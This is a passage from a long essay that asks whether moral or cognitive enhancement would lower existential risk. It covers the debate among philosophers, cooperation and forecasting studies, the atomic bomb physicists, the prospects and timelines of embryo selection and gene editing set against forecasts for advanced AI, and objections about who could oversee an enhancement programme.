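Defenders could also ask for better trials. A trial would need about 4,900 participants, half of them on a placebo, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in support for a climate law from 47 to 51 per cent. That is seven times as many as took part in the 2020 oxytocin study, but drug companies often run trials of that size. A drug for the apocalyptic residual would be far harder to test. If one person in a million is willing to commit mass murder, a trial with ten million volunteers would include about five such people in the placebo group. If the drug halved their number, the other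 group would include two or three, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

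## Whether greater intelligence makes a society safer

Researchers can measure intelligence much better than concern for future generations, so a treatment that makes people more intelligent may well arrive before one that makes them more moral. Persson and Savulescu's first paper on the subject, in 2008, warned of the dangers of having the first without the second.

### The warning and its critics

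They argued from their premise that harming is easier than helping. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give more people the means to kill millions. Somebody would want to use those means unless moral improvement reached nearly everyone, which they did not expect soon. They concluded that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and that cognitive enhancement makes this worse until effective moral enhancement arrives.

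Persson and Savulescu compared further progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of winning a little, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), replies that the prize is small only for people who already live well, and that someone whose crops keep failing has much more to gain. She adds that declining enhancement, unlike declining a lottery ticket, leaves a society exposed to all its existing dangers.

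Her main example is climate change. She thought enhancement might produce better scientists, and economists able to sell alternative energy to "brighter politicians", and that without it humanity would almost certainly find no solution. She underestimated what people could do without enhancement. In the decade after she wrote, the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent.

Fenton also points out a dilemma. Moral bioenhancement would require a lot of new science, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, so holding science back for safety would also delay moral bioenhancement. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say it would hardly be coherent for them to want cognitive enhancement put on hold. They would rather have both, with some of the faster research directed at moral bioenhancement. But they have become more critical of technology, and now speculate that its development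 has been bad overall since about the middle of the last century, and will remain so until people can handle its products responsibly.

Their compromise depends on the word "some", because speeding up all research equally would not change whether new weapons or moral treatments came first. Research on moral treatments would have to speed up more than other research, and no company or army has much reason to arrange that.

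Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), thinks Persson and Savulescu worry too much about wicked people and too little about foolish ones. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have "global village idiots", and mentions the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Cognitive enhancement might reduce idiocy, which moral enhancement probably wouldn't, and it could save lives immediately by making pilots and emergency doctors more alert. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous, but they claim only that moral improvement is necessary for safety, not sufficient.

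Harris is right that cleverer people would make fewer mistakes with a given machine, but more people would also be able to operate it. If enhancement halved each person's chance of causing a laboratory accident and let four times as many people work with deadly viruses, the expected number of accidents would double.

He also regards better reasoning as moral improvement, and calls science and education "our only proven form of moral enhancement to date". The classes on eating meat give this view some support. But people can reason very well for terrible ends. When the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg, their average IQ was 128. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Nazis deported most of its Jews, scored 141.

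### Can anyone raise one without the other?

Some philosophers think this dispute rests on a false division between cognitive and moral enhancement. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon argue that cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, and that knowing more facts is only part of this. They imagine Derek, who memorizes sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. Derek lacks wisdom, and most philosophers who write about wisdom hold that a wise person cannot be wicked. Anyone who aims at a flourishing mind is therefore already aiming at something moral.

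They also argue that moral enhancement can improve judgement. It would work partly on emotions, and many philosophers think emotions contain judgements. To be angry with someone, for example, is at least partly to judge that he has wronged you, so making your anger fairer means improving your judgement.

This may be true of the ideals, but we can infer little from it about actual treatments. A drug that improved only memory would still help someone learn to make a nerve agent without making them wiser, even if we defined cognitive flourishing to include wisdom.

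Carter and Gordon more helpfully suggest dropping the two labels. They would ask which trait a treatment changes, how well it works, whether people would treat one another better, and whether anyone would become more likely to create or use a destructive technology. One could instead start with a threat and look for the traits that contribute most to it. For laboratory accidents, the main trait might be carelessness, which is different from both stupidity and malice.

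Gordon later proposed a practical plan with Viola Ragonese in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. In the first stage, only scientists trying to develop moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancement, after psychological screening. The second stage would begin once they had found a safe and effective moral treatment. Anyone could then have cognitive enhancement, but only after voluntarily accepting the moral treatment.

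The first stage is unlikely to enhance anyone who wants to destroy civilization. If one person in a million wants to, a group of a thousand scientists has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person, even without screening. Gordon and Ragonese admit that the enhancements might leak to the public, but consider this less dangerous than having no moral enhancement. They do not say what would keep the scientists in their field. An enhanced pharmacologist could leave to work for an AI company or a weapons laboratory, probably for a much higher salary.

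The second stage has a bigger problem, because it assumes that people choose cognitive enhancement for themselves, as they could with drugs or brain implants. But Benson-Tilsen, the advocate of strong intelligence amplification, expects the most feasible methods to be genetic ones, which parents would use before a child was born. The child could not volunteer for moral treatment first. He also thinks that restricting who gets enhancement would be unfair and largely infeasible.

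### Benson-Tilsen's case against his own proposal

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen tries to list every reason why greater human intelligence might increase the danger from AI. He disagrees with many of the reasons as he states them, but says some give him "real pause". He considers how enhancement would change the speed of everything that affects the risk. Enhancement would do harm if it sped up the dangerous activities more than the protective ones.

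He divides AI research loosely into "Red" and "Blue". Red research applies huge amounts of money and computing power to ideas that already work, while Blue research looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. Blue research would probably gain more from enhancement, because it is limited by the difficulty of the ideas. It is also harder to regulate, since inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a few people with a theory. Red research would gain mainly by recruiting enhanced people. It offers money and status, and public warnings about AI have not stopped talented people from joining it.

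Regulators would probably gain less than either. They have to explain the danger, negotiate with one another and withstand lobbyists, all of which require time more than intelligence. Most would also be adults whose own intelligence had not changed. Benson-Tilsen fears a threshold beyond which researchers could evade control, as people now evade taxes and pirate films.

Alignment research, which tries to give AI safe aims, might also fall further behind AI development. AI developers can try many ideas at once and combine the ones that work. Alignment researchers often make progress by discovering why an approach must fail, and newcomers must learn about these failures before they can contribute much. Adding many fairly clever people would therefore help AI developers more than alignment researchers, whose field would benefit mostly from a few people of extraordinary ability.

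This complicates the general case for enhancement. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test most strongly supports small increases in everyone's intelligence, but on this account those increases are the most likely to speed up AI without making it safer.

Enhanced people might also have troublesome characters. Parents willing to defy public disapproval to enhance a child might pass on their contempt for caution. A child who grew up cleverer than everyone around them could become overconfident, and if the first generation formed a close community, its members might all make the same mistake. Governments could also rush their AI programmes for fear that another country's enhanced citizens would overtake them.

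Benson-Tilsen suggests that raising people's IQ without making them wiser might be disastrous, like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. If the child had both, little harm would come of it. Benson-Tilsen would like to find a way to measure wisdom, and thinks that better ideas combined with some extra intelligence could increase it. There is currently no accepted test of wisdom that a treatment could target.

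Another reader noted that about 11 million people should have an IQ above 145, assuming a world average of 100, yet almost none of them are trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Later estimates in the discussion were lower. The reader concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic good sense. But hardly anyone else is trying either. If a thousand people worldwide work on the problem and half of them have IQs above 145, that is one in 22,000 people in the high-IQ group and one in 16 million of everyone else. People in the high-IQ group would then be about 700 times as likely to work on it. Unfortunately, they may also be hundreds of times as likely to work on building AI.

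### Cooperation among clever players

Economists have tested whether groups of more intelligent people cooperate better. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) gave students a standard test of reasoning with patterns, sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, and had each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma among themselves for money. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the same partners would play another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. At first the groups cooperated about equally often. As they gained experience, the higher-scoring groups came close to full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the lower-scoring ones.

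The experimenters also grouped players by agreeableness and conscientiousness, but these traits had only a temporary effect. This should trouble supporters of moral enhancement, because it suggests that kindness can be less useful for lasting cooperation than the ability to foresee that cheating now will lead to losses later. More intelligent players also seem to make fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies. In later experiments by the same team, groups of mixed intelligence cooperated more on average than groups separated by intelligence. The less intelligent players gained more from mixing than the others lost, so enhancing only part of a population might still help the rest.

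Garett Jones (2008) found a similar pattern in prisoner's dilemma experiments that American universities had run between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average SAT score. This is weaker evidence, because universities with high scores also tend to have richer students and differ in other ways.

Both findings are encouraging for fisheries and trade agreements, where the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. They are much less encouraging for weapons, because a state considering a safe first strike may expect no further dealings with its target. When Proto's team lowered the chance of another round to 50 per cent, the higher-scoring groups no longer cooperated more than the others.

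Cooperation in the game also harms no one outside it. Members of a terrorist cell have to trust each other too, and intelligent ones, such as the science graduates in Aum Shinrikyo, would presumably be better at it. Better cooperation among such people would make a Type-1 technology more dangerous.

Students in these games also know the payoffs and decide for themselves, whereas governments decide through arguments among ministers, generals and parties, often with poor information about the other side. Most of these officials are already well above average in intelligence, so we may not be able to infer the effect of making them more intelligent from comparisons between stronger and weaker students.

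### Bias and foresight

Rival governments are more likely to reach agreement if each can read evidence fairly. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested whether skill with numbers helps people do this. They showed 1,111 American adults an invented table of results. For some participants, the table described a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More users than non-users recovered, but the recovery rate was 75 per cent with the cream and 84 per cent without it, so the cream seemed to do harm. Most participants got this wrong, though those who were good with numbers did much better.

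Other participants saw the same figures presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan's team concluded that people use their numerical skill to defend their political side.

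Later studies have cast doubt on this. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) used a large, representative American sample. Neither team found that numeracy made political bias worse or that it eliminated the bias.

Forecasting results are more favourable to intelligence. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 political events from the tournaments mentioned earlier. People who scored higher on intelligence tests were more accurate, but the correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences in accuracy. The effect may be larger in the general population, because most of the volunteers were above average in intelligence. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and working in a team also helped.

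Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that ordinary volunteers in forecasting tournaments scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 70 per cent of the public, and the best forecasters higher than about 80 per cent. Few of them were geniuses. Extra intelligence probably helps a good deal with forecasting below an IQ of about 115, but the tournaments provide almost no evidence about its effect at 160.

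### The scientists who built the bomb

Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined data on nearly four million people in 31 countries and found that average IQ scores had risen by almost three points a decade since 1909. The same period included two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons, but also the spread of democracy and a long peace among the great powers. So much else changed that the rise in scores is weak evidence about whether intelligence makes a society safer, and some of the rise probably reflects greater familiarity with abstract puzzles.

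The physicists who developed the atomic bomb are a better test, because they were exceptionally able people working on an extremely dangerous technology. In a memorandum of March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235. Their figure was much too low, but it persuaded the British government that a bomb was practical. They also warned that there would be no effective defence against such a weapon, and that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians. They still recommended building it, in case Germany did.

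Other warnings followed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was finished, to prevent an arms race. Churchill suggested confining him. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck predicted that Soviet physicists could make a bomb within a few years, however well the United States kept its secrets. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, thought they might need twenty years. The Soviet physicists took four years, with some help from spies, including the gifted Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs.

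The scientists therefore saw the danger sooner and more accurately than most of the people they worked for, much as Benson-Tilsen would expect, but this did not stop them from building the bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who quit the project on grounds of conscience.

Intelligence did not lead them to agree, either. Franck's committee wanted to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land, whereas Robert Oppenheimer and three other leading physicists advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Yudkowsky and Soares use John von Neumann, one of the inventors of game theory, as a measure of the ability they hope to surpass. He helped to design the Nagasaki bomb and later favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal.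 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The United States did not take his advice, and the world has so far avoided a nuclear war, though perhaps partly by luck.

Cleverer physicists might have given even better warnings, but they might also have built a bomb for Germany or the Soviet Union in time for it to be used in the war. In 1944, Bohr needed a prime minister who was willing to listen. Greater intelligence might have helped if it had made Churchill more willing to consider an argument he disliked, but Kahan's critics give little reason to expect that it would have.

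### What speeds up most

Whether protective work would speed up more than destructive work depends partly on how much of each is hard thinking. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a task. If hard thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and enhanced people think *k* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast. The table assumes *k* = 5.

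| Share of the project's time spent on hard thinking | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 1.01 times |

Much protective work is near the bottom of this table. In January 2020 Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of a Covid vaccine two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. Testing it and getting it authorized took another eleven months. Faster thinking about the design could have saved at most two days. Someone developing a virus as a weapon also has slow laboratory work to do, but doesn't need to run a clinical trial on 30,000 volunteers.

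The formula leaves out that clever people might find a different way to protect people. They could invent a faster method of testing vaccines, or air filters that make many new viruses harmless. Such inventions are the best hope for Benson-Tilsen's side, and also the hardest part to predict.

Researchers could measure some of the rest. They could estimate *f* for biosecurity, alignment and AI development by recording how people in each field spend their time. Cybersecurity would be a fairly safe field for experiments. Teams of different ability could attack or defend copies of the same computer network, which would show whether extra ability helps attackers or defenders more. AI assistants also offer a rough preview of enhancement, and companies could compare how much time the assistants save in safety research and in making AI more powerful.

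Finding out where very able people choose to work would be just as important. American psychologists have followed thousands of mathematically gifted children since the 1970s, and someone could count how many went into weapons design, AI development, public health or arms control. If ten enhanced people build dangerous technology for every one who works on defences, each defender would have to achieve at least ten times as much as each builder to keep defences from falling further behind.

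## How soon biological enhancement could matter

Nobody has yet produced an enhanced defender or builder, and most plans for doing so start with an embryo. A child conceived this month will turn 25 in 2052, so even a perfect genetic method would do almost nothing about a danger that arrives in the 2030s. The methods that might produce people of unprecedented ability do not yet work in humans. Treating adults would avoid the wait, but existing treatments have small effects.

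### Choosing among embryos

In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and implant one at a time. *Embryo selection* here means implanting the one with the best polygenic score for intelligence. It is the only genetic method of raising intelligence that parents can already buy. Compared with picking one of the couple's embryos at random, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

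gain = m(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. m(n) is the expected highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is about 1.54 for ten draws. The formula divides R² by two because only about half of a population's genetic variation occurs among full siblings. With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √(0.10/2), or about 5 points.

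| Variation the score explains (R²) | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 21% | 5.7 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The best-known early estimate came from Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports their figure of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, which matches the bottom row of the table. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos and a score that captured all of this variation. Even so, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

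In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men, whose DNA they combined to simulate embryos. The best of ten embryos gained about 3 points and the best of five about 2.5. Adding more embryos increases the gain only slowly. A thousand embryos give 2.1 times the gain from ten by the exact values of m(n), and 1.7 times by the simpler approximation that Karavani and colleagues used. Improving the score helps more, since quadrupling R² doubles the gain.

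Researchers disagree about how far polygenic scores can improve. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the most that such a score could explain at 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families, based on a large sibling study. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then give a gain of about 6 IQ points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

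Companies claim more. In April 2026, researchers at a company that sells a genetic score for intelligence published *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, which tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Sibling tests are important because, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, some early scores partly picked up genes that were common in well-off groups, which doesn't help in choosing between embryos from one family. The new score's results correspond to an R² of about 13 per cent on a short reasoning test, or 21 per cent after correcting for the test's unreliability.

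The correction is reasonable, because genes affect a person's ability, not their luck on the day of the test. But the company keeps the details of the score secret, so outsiders can't fully check it. The company and its critic also disagree less than they seem to. The uncorrected 13 per cent is just below the critic's ceiling of 14, and the same correction would raise that ceiling too. Both figures imply a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos, or a little over 7 with the correction.

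### From ten embryos to one child

Few couples have ten healthy embryos. A typical round of treatment yields about five, and the one with the highest score may not result in a birth. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used records from two groups of patients to account for losses from abnormal embryos, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. With the best genetic score available in 2016, these losses reduced the gain from about 3 IQ points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the same proportion were lost today, a gain of 7 points would become 1 or 2, though young, healthy couples would lose less.

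The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, selection raises a child's expected IQ from 100 to 106, with a 95 per cent chance that the child's actual IQ will fall between 88 and 125. The child would still have about a one in four chance of being below average.

Companies have been quicker than the medical profession to endorse polygenic embryo screening. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes the company's scores for 17 diseases and calls the technology "ready for embryo screening". The 2025 review *Foretelling the Future* calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling, not from the health of actual children. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026, says that fertility clinics do not offer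 it as standard care and that professional societies have warned against it. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* reported only modest differences in breast cancer scores between embryos from the same couple.

Laws on embryo selection vary by country. British clinics may screen embryos only for serious diseases, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that some British patients were getting round this restriction by requesting their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company. The United States has no federal law against choosing an embryo for its expected IQ, and Live Science (2026) notes that little compels companies there to reveal the studies behind their products. In *Precautions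 for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) asks policymakers to consider prohibiting the practice, with a possible later exception for serious diseases that begin in adulthood.

Low uptake would limit the effect even without a ban. Fewer than 3 per cent of American babies come from IVF. If one in ten of their parents chose embryos for IQ and the children gained 4 points, the average IQ of that year's babies would rise by about a hundredth of a point. About one in ten thousand selected children would have an IQ above 160, compared with about one in thirty thousand other children. In a comment on *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's forum post arguing for genetic enhancement, one reader claims that reducing lead poisoning raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen supports that too, but it would not produce the exceptionally able people he wants.

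Public opinion might change. In polls cited in a National Academies presentation, 18 per cent of Americans said in 1969 that they would use IVF for infertility, but 53 per cent said so in 1978, after the first IVF baby was born healthy. In 2004, 28 per cent approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence.

### Editing embryos

*Germline editing* changes the DNA of embryos, eggs, sperm or their precursor cells, so that the change is inherited. It could give a child variants that neither parent has. In 2018, the researcher He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, altering a single gene to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

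Raising intelligence would require many edits, because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. If an average edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of doing serious damage, the chance of avoiding serious damage across all 50 would be about 61 per cent. The 105 points that separate an average person from Benson-Tilsen's target would take 525 edits, and that chance would fall to about one in 200.

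Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A variant in a polygenic score is often just a marker that tends to be inherited with a nearby, unknown variant that affects the trait. Parents who select an embryo with the marker usually get the causal variant too, but editing only the marker would not change the trait.

Michael Zuccaro, Dieter Egli and colleagues (2020) found another problem when they used CRISPR to cut a chromosome in human embryos. About half the cuts went unrepaired, and embryos then lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer editors that do not cut through both strands of DNA may be safer.

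Most countries with a policy on germline editing prohibit it for reproduction. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. In May 2025, three international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, Preventive, a new American company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Even if such work succeeds, correcting one disease gene is much easier than changing hundreds of variants at once.

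### Eggs and sperm from the laboratory

The most powerful method on paper begins with *in vitro gametogenesis*, which means making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory. It would let a couple choose among hundreds of embryos instead of five. It would also let scientists fit many generations of selection into a few years, as Shulman and Bostrom described:

1. Create a number of embryos and pick those with the best scores.
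2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then implant an embryo.

Robert Sparrow calls this *In vitro eugenics*. If every round added 7 points, gaining the 105 that Benson-Tilsen wants would take 15 rounds, or seven to eight years. But selection would gradually use up the genetic variation unless the process started with many donors, and with many donors the child might be only distantly related to the people who raised it. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

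Scientists have bred healthy mice from laboratory-made eggs, but human cells are harder to work with. In September 2025 a team in Oregon reported making 82 human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. After fertilization, about 9 per cent developed for roughly six days, and their chromosomes were abnormal. That year Katsuhiko Hayashi, who led much of the mouse research, told the Guardian that he was about seven years from making viable human eggs or sperm. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033, from the prediction site Metaculus, for the first birth after repeated selection, but doesn't give the forecast's date.

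It is also unclear whether the scores would still predict intelligence so far from the normal range. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that people whose scores were three standard deviations above average were one to two standard deviations above average on cognitive and educational measures in adulthood. The relationship was linear across the range studied. But with an R² of 21 per cent, an embryo would need a score about 15 standard deviations above average to have an expected IQ of 205, and nobody has ever had a score that high.

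Benson-Tilsen's proposal would require only a small fraction of enhanced children to reach that level. He estimates that ten standard deviations of selection on the score would add about 50 points, giving an expected IQ of 150. If ability still followed a bell curve, about one in 20,000 of these children would reach 205, or 50 per million. The proposal would then take hundreds of thousands of births.

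### Drugs and implants for adults

A pill that made today's researchers much more intelligent would help far sooner. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults and found that a dose of modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21. On the IQ scale, those gains would be 2 or 3 points, and they would last only until the drug wore off. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people such drugs and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The volunteers worked harder on the drugs but chose worse combinations.

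Brain implants mostly restore lost abilities. Neuralink's device, which has 1,024 electrodes, lets paralysed people control a computer. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a large improvement in problem-solving would require more than a million connections, about a thousand times as many as Neuralink's device has. In his *FAQ* on whether AI is coming too soon for genetic enhancement to help, he says each tenfold increase could take several years of research. Nobody knows how to use the extra connections to make a person think better.

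Gene editing might work in adults too. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed for his mutation. This was possible partly because the faulty gene was active in the liver, which absorbs the particles that carry the editor. Reaching billions of cells in an adult brain would be much harder, and many of the genes that influence intelligence have most of their effect before adulthood.

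Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to enhance adults, but without one he doubts that adult enhancement would be any faster. Billions of people already provide evidence about which genes go with intelligence, while each adult volunteer for a new treatment might provide one result a year. Testing on animals wouldn't help much, because nobody has a good way to compare their intelligence with ours. His argument seems sound for large increases in intelligence. It doesn't rule out a drug with a modest effect, but a new drug usually takes ten years or more to develop, and there is no obvious candidate.

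The same delays apply to moral enhancement. Genetic scores predict kindness even less well than they predict intelligence, and a drug for altruism would still need years of trials.

### The calendar

An optimistic schedule for genetic enhancement might look like this. The dates for repeated selection after 2033 are invented, on the assumption that every step goes well.

| | Embryo selection | Repeated selection |
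|---|---|---|
| The method works in humans | Now | 2033 |
| Tests and approval finish | Not required in the United States | 2038 |
| First births from now | 2027 | 2040 |
| The first children turn 25 | 2052 | 2065 |

Five years of testing the procedure could miss harms that do not appear until a child is ten. Benson-Tilsen thinks data on existing people could replace much of the testing. That is more plausible for ordinary embryo selection than for children whose scores fall outside the range in the data. AI could speed up the laboratory work, but researchers would still have to wait to see how the children develop.

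Forecasts for advanced AI vary widely. Amodei's forecast of one or two years would end in 2027 or early 2028. In July 2026 the median forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later median forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

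Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely, so the chance that it arrives by 2050 is about 40 per cent. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Amodei runs a company that benefits if people believe powerful AI is close.

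Even on the experts' dates, a child conceived today would turn 25 slightly too late. People produced by repeated selection would come later than every median here. But a median leaves half the probability on later dates, and a forecaster whose median is 2050 gives considerable weight to the 2060s and beyond.

### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a mind that would probably take over the world soon after its creation, a stricter definition than the forecasters used. But he thinks nobody should be more than 80 per cent sure that it will come so soon. In his view, today's AI mostly copies ideas that people worked out first, and is still far worse than people at producing good new ones. This account may explain how AI got its present abilities,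 but it doesn't show how far the same methods can go, especially as AI companies also train their systems by trial and error.

His main reply calculates the chance of survival under a constant yearly risk. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year and will kill everyone unless something has already made the world safe. The chance of surviving for 40 years is 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9 per cent, and for 50 years it is 7.7 per cent. Making the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 therefore lowers the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, it lowers the risk by about 1 point.

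| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 40 years | Chance of surviving 50 years | Benefit of the earlier rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

The benefit is greatest when the yearly risk is about 2 per cent, because a lower risk leaves less to prevent and a higher one makes catastrophe more likely before the remedy takes effect. The top row uses Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, so a slow remedy could be more useful against nuclear weapons than against AI, provided that cleverer people would make such a war less likely.

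The argument also applies to people who think AGI is probably close but aren't certain. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance to the bottom row and a 20 per cent chance to the 2 per cent row should expect a benefit of about 1.6 points. Almost all of that benefit comes from the possibility that AGI is not close.

### Would enhancement bring the rescue?

The calculation assumes that the enhanced generation finds a remedy and that nothing else would have worked by then. If AGI has only a 50 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and the enhanced generation has a 20 per cent chance of finding a remedy, the 5.2 points become about 0.5, which is still equivalent to about 40 million lives in today's population. The benefit would be smaller if a treaty, or AI itself, had already solved the problem. One reader of *New cause area* suggests making AI safe first and then using it to develop human enhancement,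 but this would not work if only enhanced people could make AI safe.

Supporters of enhancement acknowledge that it might not be enough. *If Anyone Builds It* says only that smarter people might "have a shot" at alignment. Benson-Tilsen compares trying to solve alignment within 15 years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon in that time. He hopes that if the enhanced generation failed, it could create a still more capable one. He also expects wisdom, creativity and persistence to be harder to increase than IQ. Some enhanced children would have to get these traits by chance, which is another reason he wants there to be many of these children.

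It is also uncertain whether anyone could bring the rescue forward by ten years. Childhood and training would take about 25 of the 50 years, and money can't shorten them. Research, approval, uptake and the enhanced people's own work would therefore have to take 15 years instead of 25. Bringing the rescue forward by one year, from year 50 to year 49, would be worth about 0.4 percentage points at a yearly risk of 5 per cent.

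Enhanced people could also hasten AGI. Suppose they would rescue the world in year 40, and without them it would be rescued by other means in year 50. Suppose also that the yearly chance of AGI without them is 5 per cent. If they raised that chance to 9.75 per cent in the ten years before year 40, the world would be no more likely to survive than without them. If they raised it further, they would do net harm.

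Benson-Tilsen's answer to the shortest timelines is a pause in AI development, which he calls a top priority. But he asks what the pause would be for, since people would eventually need a lasting solution. In his view, getting that solution a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. On the optimistic schedule above, the first children born through repeated selection would turn 25 in 2065. If they then needed ten years to solve the problem, a pause that began today would have to last until 2075.

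## Whether unimproved people could carry out enhancement safely

A pause until 2075 would leave people of present-day character in charge of AI for half a century. They would also have to pay for enhancement research, decide which traits to change, choose who goes first and police the results. If they are too selfish or short-sighted to control dangerous technology, they would probably do no better with a technology for altering human minds.

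### The circularity objection

In the blog post *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, Alexander Andersson, then a master's student in Gothenburg, objects that Persson and Savulescu's project would need a worldwide institution with strict principles. If people write the principles before anyone is enhanced, their own moral defects will shape what they write. If they enhance people first, an equally defective institution will have to supervise the work. Persson and Savulescu could reply that people are good enough to manage it, but then people would hardly need enhancing.

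This treats goodness as all or nothing. Owen Schaefer replied beneath the post that Persson and Savulescu needed to claim only that people are fallible. People might judge well most of the time and fail catastrophically now and then, and could use their usually reliable judgement to design a programme to guard against those failures. Andersson answered that racism, famine and global warming don't look like occasional lapses.

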